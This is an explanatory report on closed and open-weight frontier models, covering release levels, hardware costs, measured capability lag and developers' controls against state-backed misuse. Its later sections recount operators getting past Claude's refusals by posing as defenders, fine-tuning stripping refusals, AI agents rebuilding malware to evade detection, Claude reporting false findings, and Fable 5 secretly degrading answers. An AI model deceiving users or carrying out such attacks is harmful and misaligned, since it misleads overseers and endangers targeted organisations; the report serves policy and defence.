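# Closed and open-weight frontier AI models: who can run them, and how far national laws reach state-backed actors

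## What closed and open-weight models are, and who controls them

A frontier model is one of the most generally capable AI models at a given date. The company that makes a closed model keeps it on its own servers and lets people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). If the company instead publishes the file that contains the model, anyone with enough hardware can run a private copy, and the model is called open-weight. As of December 2026, the most capable public models are closed, and the best open-weight ones are a few months behind.

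Whether a model is closed or open-weight determines who can intervene when someone misuses it. The developer of a closed model can refuse a request or close an account, and the government of the developer's country can press it to do so. Nobody can do either to a person running a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. This has become a national security issue because capable models can help people break into computer systems. Those people include state-backed hackers, who may be military and intelligence units, contractors or tolerated criminals who hack for a government.

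### Weights, training and use

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights until the model predicts the material well, as Krywko explains in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. The weights hold most of what a model has learned, so the argument over access is mainly about the file that contains them.

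Using a finished model is called inference. A computer runs a prompt through the model's weights to produce an answer. The weights must be on that computer, but the user doesn't need a copy. With hosted access, the weights stay on someone else's servers, and the user only sends and receives text.

A user who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of new examples, such as text in a language that the original training neglected, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Without any new data, engineers can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on smaller machines (quantization), cut parts out, or merge several models into one. Developers of closed models sometimes offer fine-tuning too, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that these developers oversee what customers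 may alter.

A developer can copy part of a strong model's ability without its weights through distillation, which involves putting many questions to the model, collecting the answers and training a second model on them. How much this helps a rival is debatable. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, argued in Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* that distillation helps a bit but has become harder. Once models work as agents, carrying out long tasks with software tools, much of the value lies in the practice environments where the developer trained them, which customers never see.

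Developers build some safeguards against misuse into a model's weights by training it to refuse certain requests. They also use safeguards outside the weights, such as filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse and banning accounts. When developers publish the weights, only the trained refusals come with them, and fine-tuning can remove those refusals.

A published weights file is also only one part of a finished product. Lambert, in Interconnects, treats current AI systems as a mix of weights, tools such as web search, and the software (the "harness") that joins the two into something a person can use. Closed developers build all three together, but someone who downloads an open-weight model has to find the tools, the harness and the hardware.

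### The range of release

In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) distinguished six levels of access that developers can give to a model, from fully closed to fully open, and described a tension between concentrating power and limiting risk when choosing among them. Five points on that range are enough to explain who controls a model.

| Point on the range | What outsiders get | Who decides about use | Can the developer take it back? |
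|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | The developer | There is nothing to take back |
| Vetted users (trusted access) | Usually hosted access, occasionally the weights | The developer, sometimes with a government | Yes if hosted; not reliably if outsiders hold the weights |
| Public hosted access | Answers through an app or API | The developer, within the law | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | The file, under a licence | Whoever holds a copy | No |
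| Weights with data and code | The file and the means to study or rebuild it | Whoever holds a copy | No |

People often call any downloadable model "open source", but the term traditionally means more than that. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel noted in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. The Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, are an exception. The missing data matters a good deal to scientists and to companies worried about what is in a model from abroad, but much less for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and fine-tune a model.

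While the weights stay on its servers, the developer sets the terms for using the model. The researcher Toby Shevlane called this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as an interface through which the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke permission. The developer also judges what is too dangerous to offer without further protection. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a threshold the company had set itself. Given the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that the model needed stronger safeguards.

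Governments have begun to take part in that decision. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public in July 2026 only after the Trump administration reviewed it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*, called it the first American frontier model to clear a government access process. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model* goes further and proposes letting regulators, instead of developers, administer the tiers of access.

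Developers lose most of their control over a model once they publish its weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, described the effects in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). People can adapt the model in ways its developer never planned, and the developer can no longer see what they do with it or withdraw their access. Users can also run it on machines they choose without sharing data with the developer, which benefits hospitals and banks, for example, but makes misuse harder to spot. A distribution site can delete the file, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

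Once the weights are released, the developer's remaining means of control is the licence. Meta, for example, attaches limited commercial terms to its latest open-weight model. Licences can also forbid particular uses, but a developer who cannot see what users do has trouble enforcing the ban. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's models even though the licence expressly forbade it.

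Cloud companies have limited control over who uses open-weight models. Once the weights are public, any cloud company can offer the model to customers who lack the hardware, and each can refuse a customer. That customer can then try another host or download the weights.

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot make the model closed again. Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, first offered its Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service in late October 2026 and promised to release the weights on 4 November, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). For the twelve days before the release, Moonshot had the same powers over its users as any closed developer. It released the weights on 4 November as promised, and from then on it had those powers only over the customers of its own service.

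### Who stands where in December 2026

The leading closed developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all of them American. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on 3 December Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any public model, 368, on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that allows comparison over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, about three months behind, and Amazon's Ergo led the American open-weight models with 323, about six months behind. These figures cover only public models, and a developer may have had a stronger one in internal use for some time without outsiders knowing.

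Many of Moonshot's Chinese rivals also publish weights, including DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Z.ai (GLM), and the phone maker Xiaomi. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) says Chinese government support played a substantial part in their rise, alongside other factors. Such support does not make a company a state-backed hacker, and laws that reach these companies may not reach state-backed hackers at all. In the United States, Amazon, Meta, Nvidia, and the start-up Thinking Machines publish weights, as does Mistral in Europe. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with models from most of these companies.

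Several companies release both open-weight and closed models, or have switched from one to the other. Meta became known for open weights with Llama, then turned to closed models. On 15 October 2026 it released the weights of an 816-billion-parameter model, announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). By Raschka's figures, Ergo overtook it in capability within seven weeks. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) treated the release as a change of direction, but the change was partial because Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026).

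OpenAI makes the same division. It published the GPT OSS models in August 2025 (*Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025, on Hugging Face, the main distribution site for open models), but it reserves its strongest models for hosted access. Google does the same. Amazon's earlier models, Titan and Nova, were closed and made little impression. Amazon switched to open weights with Ergo. *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026), a report by the Chinese business publication Caixin, attributes the switch to growing competition among open models. Baidu, the Chinese search company, had made a similar switch earlier.

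Developers publish weights mostly for commercial reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that US export controls limit the chips Chinese developers can buy, and that publishing weights lets other companies' data centres serve the users a developer lacks the capacity for. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Nvidia benefits from open weights because it sells more chips when more people run models. Lambert doubts that many other firms have a sound financial reason to publish. If he is right, the supply of strong open-weight models depends on a handful of companies, which could withhold the weights of their next models but could not take back those already published.

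### From GPT-2 to the summer of 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared misuse. It published a small version, then larger ones, and in November the complete model. A staged release like this is meant to give researchers time to look for harm before each further step. OpenAI then released no weights for its new language models for nearly six years. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama models only to researchers who applied. Someone posted them online within about a week, and that summer Meta offered the next version for general download. Many Chinese developers built their first models on Llama.

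By then the US government was considering whether to allow open-weight releases at all. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden called for a study of "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The term referred to large general-purpose models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) carried out the study and received 332 public comments.

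NTIA assessed the marginal risk of published weights, meaning the danger they add to that already posed by closed models and other existing technologies. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. In July 2024 it advised the government to let developers publish weights while gathering evidence through research and, if necessary, compulsory audits. The government would evaluate that evidence, partly by tracking how soon open models matched closed ones. NTIA wanted it to remain able to act if the risk grew, including by restricting certain classes of weights.

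NTIA acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence of danger might appear only after someone had built or released a dangerous model. That may be soon enough for a closed model, which its developer can still withdraw, but it is too late for an open-weight model, and a restriction could only apply to the next one. In its fact sheet, NTIA (2024) also limited its advice against restrictions to "currently available systems". Two years later, OpenAI found an ability in Astra that closely resembles the hacking example in Biden's definition. President Trump had rescinded Biden's order in January 2025.

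That same month DeepSeek published R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. It shocked investors, and Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss in US stock market history. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, had already put DeepSeek's previous model within two points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a composite of four benchmarks. By February 2026 the best closed models led open-weight models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

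The debate over closed and open-weight models intensified in the summer of 2026. In June the US government put limits on Anthropic's newest models. In July Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in Moonshot's own tests, and published its weights within two weeks. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could end in "full AI communism". OpenAI nonetheless signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on such models. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* covered the signing together with a White House accusation that China was stealing from Anthropic. Caixin's *开闭源之争再起* (2026) reports that Google also signed and Anthropic declined.

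These disputes raise two questions. The first is whether only a few companies and the customers they accept should be able to run capable models, or anyone with the hardware. The second is whom a national rule can bind. The US government can readily enforce its laws against Anthropic and Amazon, but has much less power over Moonshot, and even less over a foreign intelligence officer who already has a copy of the weights.

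## Who can run a capable model: hardware, cost and the delay behind closed models

A copy of the weights is useful only to someone with a computer that can run them. The largest open-weight models need a server costing tens of thousands of dollars a month, while smaller and weaker models fit on a home graphics card. Most estimates put open-weight models two to eight months behind closed ones in 2026, and the estimates differ largely because researchers use different tests.

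### How much memory a model needs

A computer runs a model at a useful speed only if the weights fit in the fast memory attached to its AI chips. The memory needed is the number of weights (also called parameters) multiplied by the bytes each one occupies. A model with 100 billion weights takes 200 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits (half a byte).

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1.49 terabytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model card that accompanies the download, gives their precision as 4 bits each, which would come to 1.4 terabytes. But Moonshot stores the weights in groups of 32, according to SemiAnalysis. In this format each group also carries an 8-bit scaling number, which raises the average to 4.25 bits per weight.

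A standard AI server holds eight chips. With Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each, a server has 1.13 terabytes. That is too little for Kimi K3, which needs two such servers linked together. With the newer B300 chips, which have 288 gigabytes each, a server has 2.3 terabytes, which is enough, and Dell lists its B300 server as compatible with the model. Moonshot also tested K3 on chips from vendors other than Nvidia, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

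Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights, under 4%, to process each token (a word or part of a word). This design is called a mixture of experts. In all but one of K3's 93 layers, most of the weights are in 896 separate blocks, the "experts", and a small routing component selects 16 of them for each token. This greatly reduces computation but saves no memory, because the router selects again at every layer for every token, so the computer has to keep all the experts ready. The experts make up nearly the whole model. The dimensions on the model card imply about 33 million weights per expert, or 2.7 trillion across the 92 layers that contain them.

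In principle, the owner of a cheaper machine could store the experts on a disk and load them when the router selects them. K3 would need about 26 gigabytes of expert weights for every token, so a fast drive that reads 10 gigabytes a second would take 2.6 seconds per token and more than seven hours for an answer of 10,000 tokens. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* (2026) reports that Moonshot's own service produced 62 tokens a second, a rate that would complete the same answer in under three minutes. Keeping frequently used experts in memory would speed up the cheaper machine, but tasks with thousands of steps would remain impractical.

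Compression helps more. *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* is a version compressed to about 2.5 bits per weight. At roughly 875 gigabytes, it would fit on one H200 server. Compression this heavy usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and the user still needs the server's eight data-centre chips.

### How many agents fit on one server

A server needs memory for each conversation as well as for the weights, because it stores a record of the text so far instead of reprocessing all of it for every new token. This matters most for agents, which may read and write hundreds of thousands of tokens during one task.

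Moonshot designed K3 to keep this record small. Of its 93 layers, 69 keep a summary of fixed size however long the text gets, and only 24 store something for every token. If each of those 24 layers stores 576 numbers per token at two bytes each, as similar layers in DeepSeek's V3 model did, a token would take about 28 kilobytes. An agent with 100,000 tokens of context would then take about 3 gigabytes, including the fixed-size summaries. A B300 server has about 0.8 terabytes left after loading the weights, which would fit about 200 such agents after allowing for other software.

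Two hundred agents working at once would run at a tolerable speed. Together they use nearly every expert at every step, so the chips have to read about 2.1 terabytes, almost the entire model plus the agents' own records, to produce one new token for each agent. Eight B300 chips can read at most 64 terabytes a second, which gives each agent up to 30 tokens a second, and fewer in practice.

A single agent on the same server would run faster but cost as much as all 200. Cloud companies can sell access to a large model so cheaply because they fill their servers with many customers' requests. Someone who runs their own server for privacy but has little work for the model pays for a mostly idle machine.

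### What it costs, and who can pay

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, at prices that vary with the chip, the provider and the length of the contract. A month has about 730 hours, so each dollar of hourly price per chip adds $5,840 to the monthly bill for an eight-chip server. At an assumed $5 per chip-hour, a B300 server costs about $29,000 a month, or $146 per agent when 200 agents share it. At $3, it would cost about $17,500.

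Smaller models are far cheaper to run. OpenAI's two GPT OSS models, from August 2025, have about 120 billion and 20 billion weights, which take up roughly 60 and 10 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight. Willison (2025) quoted Artificial Analysis as calling the larger one the most intelligent model that could run on a single H100, an 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip, and the smaller one the most intelligent that could run on a consumer graphics card. The larger model beat OpenAI's closed o3-mini but ranked behind its o3 and o4-mini.

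The table below applies the same arithmetic to different kinds of user. The set-ups are guesses at what each could afford, and the numbers of agents are upper estimates.

| User | Plausible set-up | Monthly cost at $5 per chip-hour | Agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | A 20-billion-weight model on a home graphics card | Electricity | One or a few |
| University group | A 120-billion-weight model on one rented chip, with Kimi K3 for occasional projects | $3,650, or $29,000 in a month with K3 | About 5, or 200 with K3 |
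| Criminal group | Kimi K3 on one rented server | $29,000 | 200 |
| Mid-sized company | Kimi K3 on ten servers | $290,000 | 2,000 |
| State agency | Kimi K3 on a hundred servers | $2.9 million | 20,000 |

One server is an ordinary business expense for a criminal group that collects ransoms. A state agency's advantage is mainly scale. It can also buy the servers outright, so that no cloud company could notice what it does with them.

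Users willing to send their prompts to someone else's server can pay by the token. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) priced one attempt at a simulated network attack that used 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised prices, the attempt cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The last two are open-weight models. An agent rereads its earlier text at every step, and in April 2026 DeepSeek charged $0.0145 per million tokens for repeated text, against $1.74 for new input.

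At such prices, even a hobbyist can afford serious hacking experiments. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) gave GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim.

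### How researchers measure the lag

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. To measure it, researchers give both kinds of model the same tests, then find the first closed model that scored as high as the best open-weight one. Raschka does this with a general index of ability and dates each open-weight model from the day its weights became public. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

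The lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot released its weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December. Both figures are correct, but anyone comparing two estimates needs to know whether each one gives the lag on the release date or on a later date.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, is a good example because several groups measured it, including AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). A chart by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* gives another estimate, based on an index from Artificial Analysis.

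| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| General index (yaroslavvb) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| Short hacking tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

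DeepSeek had an interest in choosing benchmarks that favored its model, whereas CAISI committed to its list before seeing any results. Some of CAISI's tests were also private. Public test questions can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to them. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44% and 78% respectively.

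*How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 benchmarks, open models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on the public ones and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. The private figures are probably closer to the gap a user would notice on unfamiliar work, although private tests may also cover harder or different skills.

CAISI combines its benchmarks with a method borrowed from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

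p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and a higher chance when its ability is greater. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. A lag in months doesn't convey this difference, because how much ability improves in eight months depends on how fast progress is.

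Tests based on users' votes are at the other extreme. Tunguz (2026) points out in *Open Models Tack Toward the Frontier* that open models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but have never taken a clear lead. People voting on everyday questions may not be able to tell strong models apart, so this result is little evidence of how the models compare on long or specialised tasks.

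Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months across many models between January and May 2026, using the research group Epoch AI's general index. Seven months earlier, Epoch had put the average at three months, according to its overview page, *Open-weight models*. The same page lists a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that asks models about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. An overall average can therefore hide fields in which open models are much further behind.

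### The lag in hacking ability

AISI's July 2026 report put open-weight models four to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks of beginner to expert difficulty, such as finding a flaw in a web application. On these tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated network attacks, in which GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In its internal testing of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

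CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was less far behind closed models on hacking than on overall ability. It matched Opus 4.6, which was four months old, on hacking, and its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

Epoch's October estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to seven months, set beside AISI's estimate, is no evidence that the gap widened over the summer, because the difference depends on the date Epoch counted from. *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on a cybersecurity index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores: 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April, and 171 for the leading closed models in October. Epoch counted back from October, but Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 in August. Counted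 from August, the lag is four to five months, well within AISI's range. Epoch also warns that some of its scores rest on only a few tests.

In July, shortly before Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, UK AISI and CAISI tested the model together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two kinds of task. The first, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, with credit for partial progress. The final stage, running the attacker's own code on the target, matters most to an attacker. Kimi K3 reached it for none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models reached it for 20 on average.

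The second task was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Model | Average step reached, out of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 can break into small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it initial access. The simulation is easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody defends the network, setting off alarms has no consequences, and the designers built in a route to the end.

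The institutes switched off the American models' external safeguards for the tests, so the results compare raw abilities. Ordinary customers would face those safeguards. The assessment is also preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score comes from ExploitBench alone, so it is less certain than the other models' scores.

UK AISI and CAISI did not convert the gap into months, and a meaningful conversion would be hard. Kimi K3 was only about three months behind on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, but it could not finish any browser attacks of a kind that the best closed models finished about half the time. For an attacker, the more useful date is when an open-weight model first completes such attacks reliably.

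That seems to have happened within weeks. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that GLM-5.3 is strong at building complete attacks by itself, like Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before. They work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing GLM-5.3 as dangerous. But the Firefox experiment, which used GLM-5.3, is independent evidence that an open-weight model can now produce working browser attacks. Epoch scores GLM-5.3 at 160, slightly below Mythos Preview at 165.

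### The lag behind models that are not yet public

Most of these comparisons measure the delay from a closed model's public release, but the developer's own staff have the model first, and some outsiders also get it before the public. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to selected partners on 30 September 2026, two weeks before its public release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to chosen security teams, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

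This head start adds to the lag. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had been public for 64 days. If Anthropic's staff had been using Fable 5.1 for two months before its launch, the gap between Anthropic's own capabilities and those of downloadable models was about four months. Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described GLM-5.3 while Z.ai was still holding back the weights, so Z.ai was not as far behind as people who rely on downloads.

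### What could change the lag

Closed developers have the advantage in computing power. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, where most of the strongest open-weight models come from. Yet the lag between closed and open-weight models hasn't grown steadily, which suggests that ability doesn't depend mainly on computing power. Amazon's Ergo also trails Moonshot's best model, even though Amazon has ample computing power.

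One reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Moonshot says Kimi K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2. Distillation from closed models may also help open-weight developers catch up.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares open and closed models by the length of task they can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind. It finds that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so they can currently handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)). For open models the doubling time is 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source AI, also observes that the gap resets with every round of releases, and a line fitted to a few models is a poor guide to the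 next round.

Sudden advances by closed models add to the uncertainty. In July AISI cautioned that it could not predict from its results whether open models would match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 came close to both within months, so that jump didn't create a lasting lead. A later jump might, especially if the technique behind it is harder to copy.

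Developers can also change the lag by choosing when to release a model and whether to release its weights. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their next models closed, the open-weight lag would start to grow at once, even though Chinese companies had fallen no further behind. The measured lag would shrink if Anthropic and OpenAI delayed their public releases, although their private lead would stay the same.

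The delay is longer for people without a server. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models of up to a year earlier. Since then, the leading open-weight models have grown far too large for such a card. Hobbyists can still use them through a cloud host, but must wait for a smaller model of similar ability to run at home.

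## What developers of closed models can see, refuse and withdraw

In 2025 and 2026, developers of closed models used their control over accounts to act against spies, criminals and propagandists, usually after an operation had begun. They have found it harder to tell hackers from security testers, and they now reserve their least restricted hacking models for users they have vetted.

### From sign-up to withdrawal

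A developer can first control access through accounts, by turning away users from particular countries or asking for proof of identity, but location checks are weak. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, yet the Russian operators it banned in October 2026 had reached ChatGPT through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

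Identity checks help only if the person using an account is its owner. Criminals steal and trade API keys, the codes that let a program use somebody's account. The owner of a stolen key pays for the computing, and the developer's records show the owner's name. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. In Anthropic's cases, the thieves took the keys from customers and never got into the company's own systems.

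Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The purpose of that request was obvious, but trained refusals work much less well when the user hides the purpose, because the model has little information beyond the conversation.

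Filters work independently of the model's own judgement. Those on Anthropic's public models block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that such strict filters also hinder defenders, including Hugging Face's staff when they tried to analyse a break-in at the company. Looser filters would stop fewer attackers.

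Outsiders can't easily check how well the filters work. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version, so the public has to rely on OpenAI's word, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) pointed out.

Monitoring an account over days or weeks can reveal a pattern that no single request would show, but only if the developer keeps records. Some business customers use Claude under terms that say Anthropic won't retain their data. If these customers want to join Anthropic's programme for vetted security professionals, Anthropic requires them to work in a separate space where it does retain data.

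Monitoring has worked particularly well against organisations whose staff have to write reports. Russian operators used ChatGPT to write work reports for their bosses, which helped OpenAI tie several campaigns to Russia, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes similar reports by people who ran fake American and Chinese-immigrant personas. However, each developer sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points to a Chinese influence operator who used more than one company's models.

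People whose accounts are banned can open new ones, steal someone else's or switch to a different model. Developers therefore tell victims, other companies and governments what they learn. This helps only if the recipients get details they can search for, such as the network addresses an attacker used, and act on them.

A developer can also repair or withdraw a model for all users at once. Anthropic had built Fable 5 to give worse answers to certain suspect requests without telling the user. Researchers objected, and on 11 June 2026 Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, according to Towards AI's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline*. Withdrawal is much blunter because it also cuts off honest customers, as happened that month when the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

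### The espionage campaign of September 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

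Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote and ran attacks, and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The human operators made the few most important decisions. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting to attack and the choice of what to steal. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The person therefore accounted for between 1% and 14% of the time, which roughly fits Anthropic's estimate.

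Claude also reported login details that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check all its results. They mostly used ordinary open-source security tools and put their own effort into connecting them to Claude.

The operators had presented the work to Claude as defensive, so its trained refusals didn't stop them. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected their sustained activity. At its busiest, the operation made several requests a second, far more than a person could type. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities, but these steps came too late to prevent the successful break-ins.

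Check Point Research, part of an Israeli security company, noted that independent researchers disputed the account because Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as network addresses or the fingerprints of malicious files, that other defenders can look for in their own records. The objection is serious because, although Anthropic's logs are good evidence of what people asked Claude to do and how fast, outsiders could not check who those people were or what they stole. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues hacking campaigns, has since listed this one, but its description closely follows Anthropic's and calls the link to China only "likely".

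### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report, which covers December 2025 to August 2026, is easier to check because it includes indicators of compromise. Its most serious espionage case involves a Russian-speaking group that Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers whom Western governments link to Russian intelligence. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Its AI agents also checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt any that was detected. Microsoft had described one of the group's methods in July, so part of the case has a source other than Anthropic.

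Another group in the report shows how hard it can be to tell who works for a state. Its Chinese-speaking members targeted about 50 organisations, including foreign government agencies, and collected material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence. Two of them were undergraduates in Hunan, one of whom was applying for a hacking job at a Chinese security company. Anthropic banned the accounts, but it could establish only what the students did with Claude, not their relationship to the Chinese government.

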